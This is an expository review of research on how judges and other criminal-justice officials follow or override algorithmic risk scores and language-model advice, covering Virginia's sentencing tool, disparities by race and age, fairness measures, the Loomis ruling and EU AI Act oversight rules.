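The survey suggests that judges made many of the rejections because local alternatives to jail were inadequate, although the records alone could be read as showing widespread aversion. Seven in ten judges rated the alternatives available locally, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and one wrote that a first appointment with the local mental health service took thirteen weeks. A judge who accepts that an offender is low-risk still needs somewhere to send him. In a related analysis, judges imposed more non-jail sentences in districts with more treatment resources, which supports their complaint.

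Some judges were averse to algorithmic advice. One paid little attention to the worksheets and said, "I also don't go to psychics." Training probably did little to reduce this aversion, since it consisted of two slides in a presentation for new judges.

The records have an advantage over judges' own accounts, because judges cannot report an influence they failed to notice and may describe themselves too kindly. Nine of the judges in Pennsylvania told Pruss that judges dislike being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven said their own sentencing was better than their colleagues'. Garrett and Monahan cite another survey, of 137 judges in 37 states, in which many thought their own judgement more accurate than a statistical tool. The study of 62 bail judges described earlier found the opposite for nine in ten of them, which only records of decisions and outcomes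 could have revealed.

Survey answers can still be useful. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. So at least 16% reported that they often decided in line with the tool without often agreeing with its scores. Some may have deferred to advice they doubted, and others may have reached the same decision for their own reasons.

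Studying judges and their decisions does not show what happened before the advice reached them. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, most of them outside the judiciary. In Virginia, pretrial officers can formally override the bail tool's recommendation if they give the court a written reason. Many officers also acknowledged shaping the inputs or outputs in less visible ways. For instance, one of the tool's questions is whether the defendant has a job, defined in training as at least 20 hours of work a week. One officer saw no reason to exclude undeclared work, because he thought the question was meant to establish whether the person's time had some structure.

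In some jails, pretrial officers suspected that staff avoided arranging interviews by reporting that defendants had declined them. Those defendants arrived in court without a score, and a public defender told Riley that courts could hold a note about non-cooperation against them. The printed recommendation that a judge follows may be a pretrial officer's opinion, and a judge who reacts to a missing score may be reacting to a guard's decision not to arrange the interview. In either case, a researcher who compares only the final advice with the decision will misidentify whose judgement the judge relied on.

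### Advice written by language models

A score gives an official a single result to accept or reject. A memo written by a language model contains a selection and arrangement of facts, along with an argument for a conclusion. A prosecutor could reject the conclusion and still be influenced by the memo's account of what happened, so researchers would need to record that influence as well as whether the prosecutor followed the conclusion.

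So far, research on advice from language models has concentrated on the text the models produce. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo had a ChatGPT model write more than 140,000 legal memos from real police reports about common low-level offences. An experiment of this size can show patterns in what the model recommends, just as a validation study can show how well a score predicts. To learn how the memos affect charging decisions, researchers would have to give them to prosecutors in some cases and withhold them in others. The comparison of Llama 3 with the Dane County judge also cannot show how advice affects decisions, because the judge never saw the model's answers.

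Evidence from defence lawyers suggests that many professionals would not use such tools even if they had them. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 public defence practitioners across the United States. Cost, restrictive office rules, risks to confidential information and the tools' poor quality limited their use of AI.

*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested whether public defenders would use new software to forecast a client's likely sentence. The software was based on a predictive algorithm rather than a language model. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the algorithm predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But the defenders used the software so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on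 sentencing.

Part of the reason was habit and doubt about whether the software would be worth the trouble. The algorithm's design also raised ethical questions that reduced trust. Some defenders distrusted it because it lacked information they had, even though it predicted better than their intuition. Their distrust fits the definition of algorithm aversion more closely than anything in the Pennsylvania interviews, because the researchers had compared the algorithm and the defenders on the same task.

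Public defenders are advocates, so the experiment does not show how judges would respond to a forecast. The defenders also had to choose to open the software, whereas a bail judge often receives the score whether or not she wants it. The experiment is most useful as a warning about surveys, because professionals who say they would welcome a tool may rarely use it, and an authority that relied on their answers would overestimate its effect.

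### Does the field evidence rule out over-reliance?

American judges have shown little sign of deferring wholesale to algorithms. Judges in Kentucky and Dane County often rejected the algorithms' recommendations. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to a federal court decision that Garrett and Monahan cite.

A low rate of following advice does not show which advice officials follow. It therefore does not support some commentators' inference that over-reliance is a myth, at least in criminal justice. Imrie rejected 30% of her recommendations but still followed 42 of the 60 wrong ones. Judges interviewed by Yacoby and colleagues and by Esthappan described relying on scores when these were very high or very low, or when they were short of time. An average over all cases would hide mistakes made under those conditions.

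The study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl provides some evidence that judges follow bad advice, since miscalculated recommendations still influenced sentences. These recommendations came from sentencing guidelines, which may carry more legal weight than risk scores. In contrast, the study of the child maltreatment hotline suggests that staff sometimes disregarded bad advice. Together, the two studies suggest that officials catch some errors and miss others.

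This evidence is also limited because most of it concerns judges in the United States, who have high status and a professional culture that prizes independence. One told Pruss that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". A custody officer or prison official may need a supervisor's permission to depart from a rating. The 95% figure for Spain's VioGén system does not settle whether police there defer too much.

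Rank alone does not determine how people respond to algorithmic advice, and police do not always defer to it. *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, an ethnography by Brayne and Christin of an American police department and a criminal court, found resistance in both places. According to Pruss, resistance was strongest where managers could also use the technology to monitor their staff. Garrett and Monahan describe a survey in four states which found that about half of the juvenile judges and probation officers frequently overrode assessment results.

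Any authority could test for over-reliance directly by looking for mistakes in its own scores. Staff who look up records by hand will sometimes miss a conviction or type the wrong date. Suppose a court recalculates a large sample of past scores and finds 60 people for whom such an error changed the recommendation from release to cash bail. It then compares them with similar people who had the same correct scores and whose printouts contained no error. If judges required cash from 30 of the 60 but from a quarter of the comparison group, the false recommendations led to cash bail for about 15 people who would otherwise have avoided it.

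The comparison works only if the errors are unrelated to anything else about the defendant, so the court would have to check that they were not more common in, say, complicated cases. But the comparison does not require knowing how the defendants would have behaved if released, so it avoids the selective labels problem. Police custody offices and prisons could make the same comparison with their own ratings.

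## Unequal responses to the same advice

A tool can give two groups the same advice while officials follow it more often for one group than the other. Imagine 1,000 defendants from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south, with the same spread of scores. The tool recommends release for 700 people in each group. Judges follow that advice in 80% of the northern cases and 60% of the southern ones, so they release 560 northerners and 420 southerners.

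An audit of the tool would find nothing wrong, because the scores and recommendations match. Judges across the court follow 70% of release recommendations, which also looks unremarkable. The gap of 140 people shows up only when someone calculates that rate separately for each group.

Even then, the gap does not measure the effect of the advice. If judges without the tool would have released 75% of these northerners and 45% of these southerners, the advice narrowed the gap from 30 percentage points to 20. But if they would have released 60% of both groups, the advice created the whole gap by raising the release rate only for the northerners.

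### Virginia's sentencing tool

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the legislature asked a new sentencing commission to identify the 25% of non-violent offenders who posed the least risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail.

The commission's tool went statewide in July 2002. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for the offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. If the total fell below a cut-off, the judge received a cover sheet with a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge could then order probation, or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison, and still comply with the guidelines.

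Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured what happened next. Their main sample contained almost 65,000 felony cases from the two years before the launch and the two years after it. They made three comparisons:

- A regression discontinuity at the cut-off, to see whether the tick mattered.
- A difference-in-differences comparison of eligible and ineligible defendants, to find the net effect on sentences and reoffending.
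- That difference-in-differences for one group, such as the young, against the same figure for everyone else. This *triple-differences* comparison shows whether the tool affected the two groups differently.

The recommendation for diversion affected sentencing. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for diversion.

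The tool did not reduce incarceration overall. The rate among eligible defendants was 81% before the launch and 82% after it, according to the researchers' 2018 brief. New felony convictions did not fall either. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones, and the two changes cancelled out. The commission intended the tick to encourage leniency, but judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason against leniency.

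Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders had the opposite design, in which high scores widened the guidelines to allow longer sentences and low scores left them unchanged. Yet after its launch, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that a low score makes a lenient sentence easier to defend, which fits the idea from Kentucky that advice can protect a judge from blame.

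The non-violent tool's influence soon faded. The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted gradually fell from 45–50% to 35–40%. The effects of novelty and early training may have worn off, or judges may have found the tool unhelpful.

### The same score, different sentences

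In the *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article, Stevenson and Doleac compare the sentences of people with identical risk scores. The table converts their estimates into approximate percentages.

| Held constant | Black defendants, compared with others | Under-23s, compared with older defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 27% longer | 25% shorter |
| Also the sentence in the guidelines | 15% longer | 24% shorter |
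| Also the judge | 12% longer | 23% shorter |
| Also a second risk estimate that uses race | 13% longer | 23% shorter |

The guidelines account for nearly half of the racial gap, since Black defendants with a given score tended to face longer recommended sentences. The rest persists even after the researchers control for their own risk estimate, which includes race as a predictor. Black defendants' risk of reoffending, as far as the data can predict it, therefore does not explain the remaining gap. Facts missing from the data, such as the details of the offence, might still explain it.

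Versions of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* differ on where the racial gap in diversion arises. In 2019, they found no significant racial difference in how often judges followed a recommendation for diversion, but among defendants without that recommendation, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones. In a later abstract, they report that judges also followed recommendations for diversion more often for white defendants.

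Some of the unequal treatment attributed here to judges may have happened before they saw the case. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the score while they negotiate. About 30% of the people who appeared eligible had no score, partly because officials were less likely to complete the form when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

The statewide racial gap in sentences did not detectably change after the tool's launch, although the 2019 data could not rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the judges who responded most to the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise, because those judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways. By contrast, the RAND study of pretrial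 judges found smaller racial gaps among judges who followed the advice more often.

### If judges had always complied

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. They had to define compliance, because the tool recommends diversion for low scorers but provides no guidance on how to sentence anyone else. They test four rules in the appendix. The last three columns show changes in the incarceration rate, in percentage points.

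| Low scorers get | High scorers get | All eligible defendants | Black defendants, relative to others | Under-23s, relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison | Their actual sentence | −19.3 | +3.4 | +12.1 |
| 12 months in jail if the guidelines say prison, otherwise none | Their actual sentence | −7.3 | −0.2 | +7.6 |
| 12 months in jail if the guidelines say prison, otherwise none | The average for their score and guidelines | +4.7 | −2.3 | +11.4 |
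| No jail or prison | The average for their score and guidelines | −7.3 | +1.2 | +15.8 |
| *Actual sentences* | *Actual sentences* | *+1.0* | *No clear change* | *About +4* |

Incarceration rises under the third rule, probably because an average sentence is almost never zero. The simulation therefore counts a high scorer as jailed even if the judge did not jail that person.

The racial results change sign from rule to rule, and chance could explain all four results. The result for young people is much more certain. Under every rule, their outcomes worsen relative to those of older defendants, and by more than they did in reality, so judges protected young people by departing from the advice.

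Young defendants can fare worse relative to older ones even when fewer of them are jailed. About 27% of eligible defendants were under 23, which implies that the first rule would lower incarceration by roughly 10 percentage points for them and 23 points for older defendants. Under the third rule, incarceration of young defendants would rise by roughly 13 points. The published abstract lists "increased sentences for youth" as a drawback of strict adherence, but the appendix suggests that the size of this drawback, and whether it is absolute or only relative, depends on the rule.

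All four simulations assume that nobody except the judges would have changed their behaviour. If judges had been certain to follow the tool, prosecutors might have chosen different charges or offered different deals.

### Is leniency towards the young a mistake?

Virginia's tool adds 13 points for being under 30 but 9 for having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult. Few judges would guess that youth counts for so much, so those who are lenient with young people may be underestimating the risk.

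Officials may also understand the risk but have another aim. Courts have long treated immaturity as a reason to blame a person less, and every American state has a separate justice system for children. *Breaking open the “black box”* (Sawyer, 2018) gives the example of a 19-year-old whose friends drew her into stealing a car. Her age makes her less culpable, which supports a lighter sentence, but it also makes her more likely to offend again, which supports a higher risk score.

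Stevenson and Doleac favour this second explanation. They point out that judges were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people than others with the same score, which looks more like mercy than a judgement about who will reoffend. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because judges could also be wrong about the risk of reoffending in all three groups.

A judge may be lenient towards young defendants because they underestimate the risk or because they consider youth a reason for mercy. Information about risk should make only the first kind of judge harsher. After the tool was introduced, incarceration of under-23s rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Some judges may have learned that young people are riskier than they had thought. But the cover sheet did not explain why a tick was missing, so a judge who considered youth a reason for leniency could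 have withheld it because of a high score, without noticing that youth had produced the score. Showing judges how many points of the score came from age would help to separate these explanations and let judges decide how to treat age.

Leniency can increase reoffending even when it is deliberate. People just above the cut-off, whom judges were more likely to lock up, were 8 percentage points less likely than people just below it to face a new felony charge within three years. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a second study of Virginia's tool that seems to suggest the opposite. In that study, about 14% of people reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for diversion, compared with 25.71% when the judge incarcerated them instead. The comparison at the cut-off is better evidence about the effect of incarceration, because judges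 in the second study probably incarcerated the people who worried them most, so the two groups were not alike to begin with.

The law, not a validation study, determines whether sparing young people justifies the additional crimes. If the law allows judges to accept more crime for this reason, leniency towards the young is an omitted payoff rather than a prediction error, though New York's narrower bail law gave judges less discretion to do so.

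No legitimate sentencing aim makes race a reason for a longer sentence, so a racial gap in sentences between defendants with the same score is justified only if other, lawful differences between their cases explain it.

### Experiments on class and race

Court records can't establish whether such differences exist, because no two real cases are identical, but an experimenter can give judges identical ones. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, asked 340 American judges to sentence a fictional defendant convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four randomly assigned versions of the case. According to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision-making*, the versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent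 and whether risk information was included.

The information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. Averaging the results for both defendants could completely hide these opposite effects.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that risk information may trigger negative stereotypes about poor people. Judges may also treat poverty as they treat youth. Without a score, they may see hardship as a partial excuse, but when given risk information, they may focus on what a person with no job or stable home might do next. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. It also used a case designed to give judges as much discretion as possible, so the effect may be smaller where guidelines or a plea deal leave them little discretion.

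Green and Chen studied race in a 2019 experiment in which lay participants predicted defendants' behaviour with or without an algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the advice made predictions more accurate and reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, although participants still did worse than the algorithm alone.

But participants used the advice differently depending on the defendant's race. When it suggested a higher risk than they would otherwise have predicted, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black. For example, if a high score raised the prediction for a white defendant by 4 points, it would raise the prediction for a Black defendant by about 5. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the advice suggested when the defendant was Black. Green and Chen call these patterns *disparate interactions*.

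Black defendants were therefore disadvantaged both when participants followed the advice and when they overrode it. A court that only demanded more compliance, or only encouraged more overrides, would address half of the problem. The participants were not judges and their decisions sent nobody to jail, so the percentages should not be applied to real courts. The experiment does show that advice can reduce errors for everybody and still be applied unequally.

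### Race and region in Kentucky

In slides on her study of Kentucky's 2011 reform, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient bail recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores.

Her earlier paper, from 2019, found that racial disparities widened after the reform. As Stevenson and Doleac summarise it, much of the increase came from regional differences in how far judges took up the tool. This can happen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. The following counties are invented:

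| | White defendants | Black defendants | Release rate before | Release rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County where judges follow the advice | 800 | 200 | 40% | 60% |
| County where judges ignore it | 200 | 800 | 40% | 40% |
| **Both counties: white defendants** | | | **40%** | **56%** |
| **Both counties: Black defendants** | | | **40%** | **44%** |

The reform opens a gap of 12 percentage points even though no judge considers race, and the cause makes little difference to a Black defendant still in jail. Persuading judges in the second county to use the advice would close the gap, but training judges to treat individuals equally would not.

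### Three ways to measure a disparity

The Kentucky and Virginia findings depend heavily on whether researchers compare everyone in each group, people with the same score, or people who would behave in the same way.

The last approach is called *principal fairness*, a standard proposed by Imai and Jiang. It uses the principal strata from the Dane County analysis, which classify people by how they would behave under each possible decision. If *D* is the decision and *G* the person's group, a set of decisions is fair when

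Pr(*D* | *Y*(0), *Y*(1), *G*) = Pr(*D* | *Y*(0), *Y*(1))

Once we know how a person would behave if released and if restricted, knowing their group should not help us predict the decision they receive.

The three measures can disagree about a single judge. In this example, the East and West groups have 1,000 people each. East has 800 low scorers and 200 high scorers, while West has 400 low scorers and 600 high scorers. In both groups, 10% of low scorers and 40% of high scorers would offend if released. The judge releases 90% of low scorers and 50% of high scorers in each group, and cannot tell who would offend among people with the same score. Detention prevents every offence, so the only two strata are people who would offend if released and people who would not.

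| People compared | East released | West released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 82% | 66% | 16 points |
| Low scorers | 90% | 90% | None |
| High scorers | 50% | 50% | None |
| Those who would not offend if released | 84% | 70% | 14 points |
| Those who would offend if released | 70% | 56% | 14 points |

The judge treats people from East and West exactly alike when they have the same score, but not when they have the same potential outcome. A harmless person from West is almost twice as likely to be detained as a harmless person from East (30% against 16%). Brookings' *Are criminal risk assessment scores racist?* makes a similar point, that a group with a higher reoffending rate will automatically have a higher false positive rate, even when the score means the same thing for everyone.

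Comparing people with the same score is the right way to find out whether officials respond unequally to the same advice, but it doesn't test whether the scores themselves are fair. In Virginia, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low risk than Black defendants facing the same guideline sentence, partly because the tool counted employment and marital status. A judge who followed that tool exactly would pass any test based on its scores. The comparison can also wrongly suggest bias if a judge departs from the advice more often for one group because she has accurate information that the score omits.

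Principal fairness avoids both problems but is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe a person's stratum. Researchers need a randomised trial or something close to it, and assumptions about behaviour they can't see. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the Dane County trial showed no significant effect on error rates, either overall or across race and gender. That is mildly reassuring, but the trial was even less able to detect a small effect in a subgroup than in the whole sample.

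The wider literature has the same weakness. Lawson and colleagues' 2024 systematic review of 21 articles, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found little evidence that risk assessment tools had a disparate impact by race or ethnicity, but also few high-quality studies. Disparities are difficult to study partly because detecting them takes so many cases. If judges follow lenient advice about 44% of the time, as in Virginia, a researcher needs roughly 4,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3 percentage points. Few courts see that many eligible defendants in a year. Yet if a gap of that size affected all 10,000 eligible defendants in a state, 300 more people would be denied leniency.

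## Human oversight as a legal safeguard

Many laws allow officials to use algorithmic advice only if a person makes the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, court rulings, manuals and guidance documents on this condition. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the official's discretion to depart from the advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

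Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Green notes that the EU's Law Enforcement Directive places similar restrictions on criminal law enforcement agencies. These rules have little effect on most of the tools described so far, because a judge or officer already makes the final decision. Read literally, the rules don't cover decisions made by an officer who accepts every rating without thinking about it.

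Regulators have tried to close this gap. The UK's data protection regulator treats a decision as solely automated if a human has "rubber-stamped" it, and several guidance documents list very frequent agreement with a tool as a warning sign. But a high agreement rate is poor evidence of rubber-stamping, as the hypothetical Ashford custody office illustrated. If officers there overrode some recommendations just to look independent, they would mostly be replacing decisions they believed were right.

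### The Loomis ruling

The best-known American ruling on algorithmic advice is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales.

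The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should be locked up. The judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

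Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. He said that he could not check its accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret, that the scores described groups rather than him as an individual, and that the tool took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that he could check the report's list of 21 questions and answers about his record, and could argue that the scores were wrong. It also held that a judge who weighed the scores alongside other facts could still pass an individualised sentence. The court thought that including gender made the scores more accurate, and found no proof that the sentencing judge had relied on gender.

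The ruling does limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider it when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, or set the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the "determinative" factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS assessment has to list these limits and five warnings:

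- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
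- Its developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court said that these warnings should change as new research appears. They give a judge reasons to doubt a score, but no way to correct it. Suppose a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10. A judge who has read the third warning knows that the score may be too high, but not whether it is or by how much. She could ignore the score, subtract a point or two, or use it unchanged, and each response would be consistent with the warning.

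The limits are also hard to apply together, because diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether to incarcerate them. If judges divert people because their scores are low, people with high scores lose the chance of diversion, as seems to have happened in Virginia.

### A score that may inform but not decide

After Loomis challenged his sentence, the trial judge said that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the score had not been determinative. In the terms used earlier, the judge claimed that *D*(1) and *D*(0) were identical, which would mean that the advice did not influence his decision.

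Green sees a contradiction here. A tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so judges have no reason to use one that may not change any. The ruling does leave a little room for the score to affect sentences, because the other facts of a case often support more than one. If those facts justified either probation or a year in jail, for example, a low score might persuade the judge to choose probation, which the other facts would independently support. But it is unclear whether the score would then count as determinative. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, which does not settle the question either.

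An appeal court also has no good way to check a judge's claim about what he would have done without a score. A judge may not notice the score's influence, and he has a reason to deny it when defending a sentence. Justice Abrahamson, who also wrote separately, wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. That would give an appeal court some reasoning to examine, although a judge could still write a good explanation for a decision that the score had shaped without his noticing.

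The Supreme Court itself had trouble understanding COMPAS. According to Abrahamson, the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief, which she called a mistake because "the court needed all the help it could get".

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between a system's *provider*, which develops it, and its *deployer*, the authority that uses it. Article 14, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

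Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what it means for a law to name automation bias. They find no explanation in the Act's history for why it is the only cognitive bias mentioned. But officials also rely too little on algorithmic advice, as most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did. A warning that mentions only over-reliance could encourage such judges to override the advice more often and make worse decisions.

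Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the causes of automation bias do not match the Act's division of duties. A provider can design a clearer screen, but the authority decides how many cases an officer handles in an hour.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for an appropriate period, generally at least six months. An authority that wants to know whether its officials' overrides were right will need to keep records longer than that, since the Dane County trial followed each case for two years.

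Neither article sets a test for whether oversight is effective. Article 14 requires that officials be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation, but Spanish police can only raise a VioGén risk level, not lower it, which seems to conflict with the article. However, the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the ministry could argue that a one-way override is proportionate because wrongly lowering a rating could lead to a woman's death.

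### Which tools are high-risk, and from when

The Act lists several law enforcement tools as high-risk, including systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence or assess the risk that someone will offend, reoffend or become a victim of crime. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives the example of domestic violence risk assessment, which is what VioGén does. The Act's definition of law enforcement, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes carrying out criminal penalties, so a prison tool such as RisCanvi may also be covered. Systems that assist judicial authorities appear under a separate heading, for which the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives the example of software that drafts judgments.

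Some systems on the list can qualify for an exemption, but not if they profile people. The European Commission says that domestic violence tools of the kind it describes involve profiling and so cannot be exempt. A police force could not avoid the duties by showing that its officers made every decision themselves. However, the duties apply only to AI systems as the Act defines them, so an authority using a simple points scale would have to check whether the scale qualifies as one.

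None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. Separate transitional rules cover systems already in use, so the date for an established tool such as VioGén may differ.

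### Virginia's 2025 law

Virginia's rule is much shorter. The Code of Virginia (2025) requires the judicial officer or other responsible person to make every decision about pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, parole and several other stages of a criminal case, and forbids making any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Any use of a tool's recommendation or prediction can still be challenged in any way the law already permits. The rule covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data to produce recommendations or predictions, which might include a points scale.

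Delegate Cliff Hayes, who introduced the bill, said it was meant to prevent over-reliance on AI tools (WVTF, *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025). The governor returned it to the legislature with a recommendation on human oversight, and the law took effect on 1 July 2025 (The JCR, *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes*, 2025).

One earlier draft before the Virginia General Assembly would have prohibited officials from basing a decision solely on a tool's output. Another would have defined human oversight as a process in which a "qualified" decision maker reviews and approves the output before anyone uses it. The final text contains neither provision, so a prosecutor who glanced at a language model's charging memo and signed it would arguably comply.

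The law also changes little about how Virginia's judges work, since they already made every sentencing decision and followed fewer than half of their tool's recommendations for diversion. The law's main effect may be to stop a future legislature or agency from quietly automating a decision, which is useful but does not address over-reliance.

### Can oversight catch bad advice?

An official can protect Cole, the invented defendant, from a misleading score only if she has the power to depart from the advice, recognises that she should do so in his case, and does it. Supporters of oversight add that the official is answerable for the result, which gives her a reason to take care.

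Judges clearly have the power to depart from advice, and the evidence from Kentucky and Dane County shows that they use it. Other officials may have less freedom, either because the software restricts their choices, as in Spain, or because a supervisor must approve each override. Even if the law gives an officer the authority to override the advice, she could still harm her career by angering that supervisor.

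Recognising bad advice is harder. Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask those same people to check the predictions, which he considers harder than predicting unaided. That is true if the official has only the information the tool used, but some officials have information the tool lacks, and the child maltreatment hotline workers did catch some faulty scores. Still, the bail judges' record suggests that most officials who think they have spotted an exception are wrong too often for their overrides to help overall.

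Officials who could recognise bad advice may still follow it. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were. He also reports that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output. This is a problem for the AI Act, which relies heavily on training and awareness. But the research behind the finding on training and instructions mostly concerns other kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how much a well-trained custody officer would over-rely on a risk score.

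Holding officials accountable for outcomes can worsen their decisions, because the public blames them mainly for harmful releases. The bail judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before an election may have been responding to that pressure. Accountability would improve decisions more reliably if officials also had to answer for needless detention, which would require estimates of how often it happens.

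### Green's case against oversight rules

Green's second objection is that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them. If lawmakers believe that officials will catch a tool's mistakes, they may approve one they would otherwise have rejected. He thinks this happened in *Loomis*. The court was worried about COMPAS's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to see the scores because judges could exercise discretion. In his view, the court should instead have examined whether the tool was good enough to use at all.

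Oversight rules can also shift blame to the person who has the least control over the system. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed, yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

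Green proposes that an agency justify both the tool and its oversight before using either. The agency would first have to show in writing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. It would then test how people use the advice, starting with lay volunteers and moving on to practitioners, and plan how to monitor them afterwards. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the proposal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology.

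Green's rule would put the burden of proof on the agency, and that burden could decide the outcome when the evidence is weak. Dane County's trial found no significant benefit or harm. If tools were allowed until someone proved them harmful, the county could keep using the printout, but Green's rule would require the county to do without it.

Green's proposal has some weaknesses. Laboratory tests are a poor guide to what judges do in court, so an agency would probably also need a limited field trial, and Green's rule would have to allow one before full approval. Green also says that if a tool ignores relevant criteria, the agency should add them or stop using the tool. This is sensible for common factors, but no formula can include every unusual fact that might matter. Green demands evidence that human oversight works, and it would be fair to ask the same of his alternative, since nobody has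 shown that city councils are good at judging risk tools.

### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

A human decision maker may be worth having even if she predicts no better than a formula. Green cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. A score can estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court, but somebody still has to decide whether that risk justifies jailing him. Green also cites Aziz Huq's work for the view that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. The case for such a right is stronger in sentencing, where the judge has to consider blame and punishment, than in a purely predictive task.

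Human oversight can also support accountability, because a judge has to give reasons that the defendant can understand and appeal against. The appeal may fail, as Loomis's did, but it obliges the state to defend the sentence in public. This benefit depends on the judge giving her real reasons. If she cites a score only to justify a decision she had already made, or omits a score that influenced her, the appeal court will review the wrong explanation.

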